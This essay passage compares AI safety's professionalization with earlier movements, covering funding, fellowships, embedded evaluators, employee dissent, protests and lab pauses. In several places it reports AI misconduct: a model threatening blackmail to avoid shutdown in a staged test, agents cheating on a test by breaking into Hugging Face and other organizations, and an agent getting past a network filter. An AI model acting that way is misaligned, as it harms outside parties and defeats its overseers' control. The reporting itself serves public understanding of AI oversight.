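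Control of entry better explains whether the founding culture lasted. Psychoanalysts chose and trained their successors, so their culture survived. In bioethics, outside institutions created most of the jobs and had little reason to preserve the habits of theologians. Psychoanalysts preserved their culture most carefully but also punished dissent most severely, so a founding culture can survive for reasons its admirers may not like. Hackers avoided much of this trade-off between preserving a culture and tolerating dissent because they could prove their skill without a senior colleague's approval.

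An independent outside wing matters most for dissent. Earth First!, the early ACT UP and the Federation of American Scientists gave people somewhere to go when insiders stopped listening, and put pressure on the same decision-makers from outside. Bioethics also had critics, but few had a popular movement behind them or a way to disrupt a commission's work. The rival psychoanalytic institutes were independent, but they mostly competed for students and patients, which put little pressure on the institutes their founders had left.

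These three conditions often change together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A government that pays for advice may also decide who is qualified to give it, and its grants can draw people out of groups that would have criticized the government.

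## Jobs, money and training in AI safety

In AI safety, who pays, who controls entry and whether critics have an independent base are all still changing. In 2025 the field was small and funded mostly by donations. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were arranging for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and Anthropic's first choice was owned by Accenture, a global consulting firm.

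### Where people work

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. The estimate is based on a list of about 110 organizations, and the number of people working on AI safety at each was judged mostly from its website. About 600 people did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Roughly 110 worked at four frontier laboratories, 135 at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and 180 in university groups. More than 600 worked for non-profits and small companies.

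These figures are uncertain. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, but the list had 10. A member of a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from very powerful AI. The list also left out many Chinese groups, and academics who do not call their work AI safety.

Other counts are much lower. The film *The AI Doc* puts the number of people working on AI safety at fewer than 200, compared with more than 20,000 building artificial general intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. The numbers differ partly because people still disagree about what counts as AI safety.

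Employers clearly want more AI safety staff. LinkedIn reported that AI safety vacancies had risen 91 percent in a year while overall hiring slowed, according to Glavcom's *Компанії різко збільшили попит на фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. LinkedIn's category includes writing rules for the use of AI and checking that companies follow them, so many of these jobs might not have counted as AI safety in 2025. Pay at the top is high. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety research post at OpenAI that pays $295,000 to $445,000 a year. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral student lives on about a fifth of what OpenAI's median technical employee earns.

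There is a market for AI safety skills, as there was for hackers' skills after 2000, but it is uneven. Organizations are short of experienced managers and of senior researchers who can supervise others. Some general posts attract hundreds of applicants, but the employer considers almost none of them suitable. A researcher can show that a model misbehaves, much as a hacker could demonstrate an exploit, but has no comparable way to prove that a model will behave well. Employers therefore rely on other signs of competence.

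### Donors and the organizations they support

Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The publication Transformer reported that Coefficient's grants for "navigating transformative AI" have totaled more than $205 million since January 2024, and that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers across all foundations work on AI safety, and they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

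The donors have had ties to the companies from the beginning. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff compare AI safety to other elite-led movements, such as the nuclear safety community, because it treated AI as a technical problem and never built a large public membership. It therefore has few small donors to fall back on if a large one leaves.

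New money is coming, much of it from the industry. Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*. Its founders have committed to giving away most of their wealth, writes Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. If they do, AI safety will depend less on Coefficient Giving, but some of its donors' wealth will depend on the value of a company that their grantees may need to criticize. Their donations would be far larger than the gift Eli Lilly withdrew from the Hastings Center. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Together that would average at least $400 million a year, although the companies can decide what to count as safety.

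The organizations are growing too, but more than half of the 70 technical groups on the 2025 list had five people or fewer. Reardon writes that once effective altruism had large sums to spend, it needed offices, salaries and personnel policies, and it stopped expecting newcomers to pledge part of their income, give up meat or study philosophy. After the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose founder had been a major donor, many people preferred to present themselves as a neutral professional field. Reardon thinks this was worth trying but fears that they now focus more on respectability than on the better world it was supposed to help create.

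As the laboratories grow, they also hire for other kinds of work. After one of its safety failures became public in the summer of 2026, OpenAI advertised for people to explain its safety efforts, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. The salaries of people in such jobs depend on those efforts looking good.

The pressure to find fundable work changed some environmental groups, but it seems weaker in AI safety for now, because grantmakers say they leave promising projects unfunded for lack of staff to assess them. Donors are more likely to influence the field by steering it towards certain kinds of work. Coefficient Giving has to consider its public position and does not fund some categories of project, and people with those projects have few other funders to approach.

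### Fellowships as a way in

Most researchers enter through fellowships, which give them a stipend, a mentor and a few months to complete a project. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Transformer reported that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years and that it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications each round, so reviewers can spend little time on each one, and a rejection may depend a good deal on chance. Several programmes still leave places empty because they think too few applicants are good enough.

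MATS says that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10 percent founded AI safety organizations, including Apollo Research. Less selective programmes, especially short or remote ones, may do worse. The fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, about twice the 2025 estimate of how many people worked in the whole field. Some graduates attend more than one programme, and others will find work at places the estimate missed. Even so, many may struggle to find a job unless employers hire much faster.

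A fellowship is the closest thing the field has to a credential. It shows employers that someone has done supervised research, knows the field and shares its concerns. Membership of the Alignment Forum shows something similar, but nobody needs it to get a job. Some government posts require a law or policy degree, citizenship or a security clearance, which are older credentials that the field does not control.

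Insiders therefore have partial control over who enters the field. Experienced members select fellows, often with money from the same group of donors. Few fellowships are open to people who do not do research, and they often need personal contacts instead. Psychoanalytic institutes could keep a critic from qualifying at all, but nobody can do that in AI safety, because a rejected applicant can join a university group, a government institute or Accenture. Luisa Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* (November 2026) even urged hesitant listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to change careers and join the field.

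### How close the circle is

Paul Christiano's career shows how much the institutions overlap. He worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He later became head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Transformer notes that he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. By November 2026 he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). Anyone who criticizes OpenAI, METR, Coefficient Giving or the government's testing body is therefore criticizing a place where he, his wife or his former colleagues have worked. None of these ties is improper, and Transformer's sources said that people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

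Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models work, compared academics' old distrust of the field to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Campos and Schiff quote the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They trace this partly to the early institutes. Only a minority of the institutes' members had a background in technical AI research, but their ideas still shape how people describe the problem.

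Weak outside review has done some harm. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute criticized many tests for covert scheming by AI models. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes its complaint that the tests often relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one famous test, researchers at Anthropic let models read a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to switch the model off. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Most news coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said they wanted a shocking demonstration to teach people what the risk looks like. That is a fair use for a demonstration, but it does not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary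 use, which an outside reviewer would probably have asked about.

Defenders of the close circle cite speed, a small pool of people and access to models. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to be "standing around writing". Other AI researchers also skip journals and post their papers online, so safety researchers are only partly unusual. When few people took the subject seriously, those who did were bound to know each other, but the small pool is a weaker reason now that universities have plenty of students who want to work on AI safety.

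Access is the best of these defences. Only the companies can examine their most advanced models freely, so researchers who want to study them go to work there or stay on good terms with people who do. Transformer found that even some employees had little more access than academics. If evaluators had a right to examine the models, friendships with company staff would matter less.

### Governments as clients

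Governments did much to shape bioethics, and they are important employers in AI safety too. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 75 people on the 2025 list, more than any laboratory's safety staff. The European AI Office had about 50, and the American centre had about 10. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that the American centre was about to get a new director.

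The US government has so far left AI companies to arrange their own scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the promise is voluntary and that the document signalled no regulation for now.

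Legal demand comes from the states instead. California makes the largest AI companies report publicly on how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, in which someone checks what a company reports. California's auditor registry concerns who may do the checking. Such laws give evaluators work that does not depend on a company's goodwill. They do less to make evaluators independent if the company still picks and pays the auditor, because it can look for a lenient one, as drug companies could with private review boards. Registration becomes a credential only if auditors have to meet a standard to register.

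That standard would be hard to write today. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that test results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that the results become less reliable as researchers move from a single model to many agents working together, and called the situation "a mess". A profession needs some agreed method before a court or regulator can treat its opinion as authoritative. For now, other professions can still claim the work, and Accenture's arrival suggests that consultants have already done so.

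### When the laboratories host their evaluators

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4 and used them widely for GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These tests mostly examined a model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also says that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider testing the model cannot see.

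In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Funding immediately became a problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, while non-profit evaluators would use their own funds. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture had already set up a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. The letter is the beginning of a code of conduct, but its signatories cannot discipline anyone who ignores it.

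METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it free access to their models. METR lists its tests of GPT and Claude models as partnerships, and its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, as having no company involvement. Refusing payment protects METR from one kind of pressure, but METR still needs the companies' permission to study their unreleased models.

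On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Transluce tests AI systems, and the company Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The terms below come from statements by OpenAI and the evaluators, as reported in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
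|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information and approves the staff it talks to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader study of monitoring is still under discussion |
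| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of its trained models are | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

This falls well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees at all (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

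The choice of subjects matters as much as the access. Zvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The agreements also don't cover whether the company should train such models at all. The debate is thin in John Evans's sense, but a company, rather than a government commission, is narrowing it through the terms of access.

So both companies choose at least some of their evaluators, and Anthropic also pays some. There are two reasons to expect a better result than in bioethics. First, another team with the same access can repeat a test of a model, whereas nobody can audit a moral judgement. Second, some of the evaluators have other options. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

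### Access and secrecy

Atomic scientists got to advise presidents by agreeing to keep secrets, and embedded evaluators are now negotiating a similar bargain with companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who knew of the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but it would keep the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

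Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it better terms than Eisenhower's science advisers had. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Readers will at least know that something is missing, whereas Congress often did not know that it was missing secret advice on missile defence.

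Employees may still hesitate to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Experts can advise the government more easily than they could in the 1950s. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo has testified in the Senate, and Christiano warned publicly about the danger from AI in November while on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington in the autumn to meet one representative. About six came by, asking how much time was left and what they should do (Zvi, *The AI Preference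 Cascade Reaches Farther*). Soares had no security clearance or laboratory contract to lose, so he could answer freely.

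## Dissent and changes of aim in AI safety

Some effects of the older movements' professionalization have also appeared in AI safety. Critics inside the frontier laboratories have resigned or struggled to publish, and organizations have dropped promises or changed their names. But a chief executive signed the best-known employee letter of 2026, and the older cases offer no close parallel to that.

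### What the founders changed and what they kept

From 2000 to about 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly did technical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI safe to build (MIRI, 2025). It now campaigns to stop anyone from building such AI. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, they found politicians and the public more willing to listen to warnings about extinction than expected. They decided that an international agreement to halt development, though unlikely, was more likely than a technical solution in time. In early 2024 MIRI announced that public communication and policy were its new priorities. One staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research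 was still MIRI's main strength and that regulators needed technical evidence more than philosophical arguments.

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. By the end of that year MIRI had about seven people working on communications, another team drafting a possible treaty, and only a little technical alignment research. MIRI reported that members of Congress had found the book valuable, but said it was too early to judge the effect.

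When MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, it did not know whether people who had paid for research would pay for campaigning. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, and that 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. MIRI had already been campaigning for two years by then, so these gifts cannot explain its decision to campaign. Its leaders still want humanity to survive the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and they changed their methods because the old ones had failed.

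They did give up the founding culture's habit of working quietly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an early field that expected a small group of very clever people to solve the problem and avoided publicity partly for fear of starting a race. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest.

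Other early members worry about habits the field has kept. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, conducted around 2024, the main complaints were that the field argued too theoretically and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought it relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals, which made it hard for outsiders to tell its stated motives from a desire for power. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Unlike in bioethics, where new institutions pushed the theologians aside, some people who shared the fears of the field's founders now run the institutions in AI, so their colleagues find it harder to treat those institutions as opponents.

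### Resignations, secrecy and employee letters

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI until May 2024, when he resigned and complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. NDTV reported that in September 2026 another researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up money makes such a warning more credible. But OpenAI lost an internal critic when Leike left, as environmental groups did when David Brower and Dave Foreman left to found new ones.

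People who resign can inform the public only if they are free to explain why. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them, according to The Hill. They asked the companies not to forbid criticism about risk. OpenAI had already promised to release most former employees from agreements not to disparage it, after the press reported that people who refused to sign could lose their shares. Ordinary confidentiality rules remained, and staff can still lose their jobs in a dispute over what they may tell outsiders, as three OpenAI employees did around the start of October 2026.

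Limits on publication attract less attention than resignations. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind might hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Companies have good reason to protect methods that a rival could copy, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company delayed a paper for that reason or because the findings were awkward.

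Employees can achieve more together when they object to something specific. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* reports that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI with drones, after its staff protested.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that employees published on 28 July 2026, had far more signatories and was much less specific. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter warned that companies might soon automate AI research, that development could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing development. About 1,170 people had signed an early version, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories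 included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, several founders of Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

In response, OpenAI told CNN that it agreed development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman said in an interview that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

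The letter was easy to agree with because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praises the drafting for this reason. The drafters wrote "pacing" instead of "pause" and left the danger of extinction unstated, so people who disagreed about how bad things were could still sign. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said that people had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

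The letter is therefore only partly dissent. The signatories disagreed with their industry's prevailing practice, but many of their employers said they did too. The signatories also committed themselves to nothing, unlike the physicists who gave up grants in the 1980s by pledging to refuse money for Star Wars. The letter did show employees at rival companies how many people at competing firms shared their worry. Two months later, executives of several of the companies signed the voluntary White House accord on outside auditors, which was much less than the international tools their staff had asked for.

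### PauseAI, Stop AI and the street

Protest groups have tried to pressure the laboratories from outside. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful models and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is more confrontational, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that he did this because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

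The protests have been small. When Trazzi organized a march on Anthropic's offices in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly white men. One of their demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. If she is right, the founding culture has carried over to the protests and limits how many people join them.

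Opponents could use two incidents against Stop AI and PauseAI. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. Both groups condemned violence after the first incident, and PauseAI did so again after the second. The messages do not make PauseAI responsible for the attack, but the episode shows that an open group has little control over the people who pass through it.

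Moderate organizations have quickly distanced themselves from violent rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

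### The argument over a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, set out the case against a popular movement in September 2025. In Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Useful policies keep changing because the technology does. Supporters who had rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal limit on the computing power used in training, would now be defending an outdated demand. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but in a movement a change of demand feels like betrayal.
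2. Supporters cannot see whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count deaths. Nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction.
3. More popular causes will take the movement over. Most people who dislike AI are thinking of jobs, the environment or big companies, and leaders with no clear safety demand will drift towards those.
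4. Organizing the public makes its existing support look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed that opposition to it was spontaneous. Its supporters could have dismissed the same opposition if safety donors had organized it.
5. The public will blame expert organizations for whatever protesters do. Radicals can help moderates if people can tell them apart, but that is difficult when both depend on the same few donors.

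Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. His example is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Supporters of a broader base answer that politicians will act on AI without waiting for the experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would pass something on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that had organized would shape it. The industry has already organized, and Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy does not think that advocates can compete with that money by appealing to fear of extinction unless they ally themselves with people who have other complaints. There are many such people, and an NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI less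 favourably, on balance, than the American immigration enforcement agency.

They reply to the worry about capture by arguing that a focus on extinction has little public support to lose. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Sherman, whose own main concern is extinction, describes jobs, children and data centres as "side roads" to the same destination. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, also raises fairness. He grew up in India and doubts that a field with so few people like him will find solutions that benefit him.

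Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, think AI safety could copy the climate movement's mixture of tactics. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report, admits that climate campaigners share the goal of slowing and reversing warming, while striking screenwriters and researchers worried about superintelligence have no shared goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, expects that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm an alliance of such different groups. He cites the quarrel over data centres' use of water as an example. Rogers thinks experts underestimate how much the public can understand.

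The older cases support parts of both arguments. The Sierra Club's troubles after it widened its agenda fit Leicht's fear of capture, although nobody has shown that the wider agenda caused them. The failure of the American climate bill in 2010 fits McCoy's warning, because its supporters had access in Washington but little organization in the states. Leicht's first point looks weaker than it did in 2025. In March 2026 protesters asked chief executives to promise to pause if others did. By July one of those chief executives had signed a request for the tools needed for such a pause. The breach at Hugging Face and the speed of AI research probably did more than the protesters to bring this about, but their demand had not become outdated.

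The breach also tested Social Change Lab's view that a movement needs a "trigger event", along with grievances, leaders, resources and political openings. More than a thousand employees signed a letter after the breach, but no crowd of similar size gathered outside OpenAI. A larger group of outsiders had already signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence, which the Center for AI Safety reported had more than 50,000 signatures. But signing takes little effort, and campaigners have not yet shown that they can turn those signatures into votes. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, but that campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to abolish slavery.

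### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

The three questions about mission drift are whether aims changed or only tactics, whether the change followed evidence or incentives, and whether the founders would have accepted the reasons. Anthropic's change to its safety policy is hard to judge on all three. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

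Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. A less generous reading is that the company dropped a promise when keeping it might have become expensive. A few months earlier, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US had warned against seeing some AI companies as "good guys" when all of them were in the same race.

Anthropic still says it wants AI to be safe, so officially only its tactics have changed. But the pledge was the part of the policy most likely to cost it money, so dropping it may reflect a change of aim as well. The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic was responding to something it had learned. It already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It may have learned since then that neither rivals nor governments would bind themselves in the same way, but it also had far more business to lose. The founders'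 approval is weak evidence, since they still run the company and made the change themselves. People who took jobs at Anthropic because of the pledge would be better judges.

If the change was tactical, Anthropic should slow down when it has a lead and support rules that would bind it and everyone else. There is some evidence of both. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. These measures were limited, and they are harder to hold Anthropic to than the old promise was. Outsiders could compare that promise with what Anthropic did, which they can hardly do when the company decides case by case.

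OpenAI went further. According to Nolan, it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach. In August it also suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

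In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported a growing consensus that no laboratory could slow down alone. OpenAI then did so, at least briefly. This is only weak evidence against that consensus and against the simplest story of companies sacrificing safety to profit, because safety and profit both favored slowing down. Few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers, and after the summer's headlines another accident would have been very costly. A long pause over a model that worked well, for a danger that only the company's safety staff had noticed, would be stronger evidence.

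### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a way to stop regulation from holding back American companies, though the centre would still test models for threats to national security.

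The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected when the British government's AI institute stopped including bias in its work. Other critics saw the change as a concession to the Trump administration, whose vice-president had attacked excessive caution about AI at a summit in Paris days earlier. The timing supports these critics, because no new finding about AI preceded either the British or the American change, and the American one followed a change of government.

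Britain's institute seems to have narrowed its remit more than it changed its aim when it was renamed, since it published a critique of scheming tests five months later and remained one of the field's largest employers. Those who had set it up to study the most extreme risks might have accepted the new name, but the narrower remit was a real loss for anyone who had wanted the institute to protect the public from unfair decisions by AI.

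The American centre is closer to drift, because its political leaders added helping industry to its purpose. Its tests can still be honest and useful. Finding a serious danger in an American company's model would show whether the centre had drifted, because it would have to choose between publishing a warning and protecting the company's lead.

### Safety research that improves products

The third change, which has no date, is that safety work also came to serve commercial purposes. In the 2010s safety researchers developed a method in which people compare a model's answers and a company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The researchers wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as rules. The method also made chatbots follow instructions, which helped turn language models into products. Much of the later safety work also has commercial value, because a model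 is easier to sell if it refuses dangerous requests, admits uncertainty and stays within its instructions.

Researchers who do this work say they need to study real models, and that companies adopt safety methods more readily when these also improve the product. Transformer reports that sceptics call some of it "safetywashing", because a company can point to its safety team while building more powerful models as fast as before. Another worry is that research on today's products will draw people away from problems that may appear only in much more capable systems, even if each project is worthwhile.

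The founders disagree about the reasons. Paul Christiano helped develop training on human preferences, while MIRI's leaders thought that most such work avoided the hard part of the problem. So the third question has no single answer for AI safety, and the second is hard to apply because a result can be both good evidence and commercially useful.

It is more useful to look at work that no product needs. Transformer credits safety researchers with winning substantial computing power for alignment research inside the laboratories. But such a promise has failed before. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to the team that Leike helped to lead. When he resigned less than a year later, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research. Outsiders could judge for themselves if companies published what share of their computing power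 went to safety research with no commercial use, and whether that share fell before a major release.

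## How far these histories can guide expectations for AI safety

Using the six histories to predict what will happen to AI safety means accepting three premises:

1. The earlier movements were like AI safety in the respects that matter.
2. Professionalization caused what happened to their cultures, dissenters and aims.
3. The same causes are now at work in AI safety.

A forecast requires all three, and the six movements must also be a fair sample, but a warning requires much less. Evaluators can learn from Dan Geer's dismissal that an employer may protect a powerful client's interests without being asked, even if AI safety turns out to be quite unlike the security business of 2003.

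### How researchers have used such comparisons

Most published comparisons between AI and the past are about governing a technology, and nuclear weapons are the most common example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, that software is much harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that many uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

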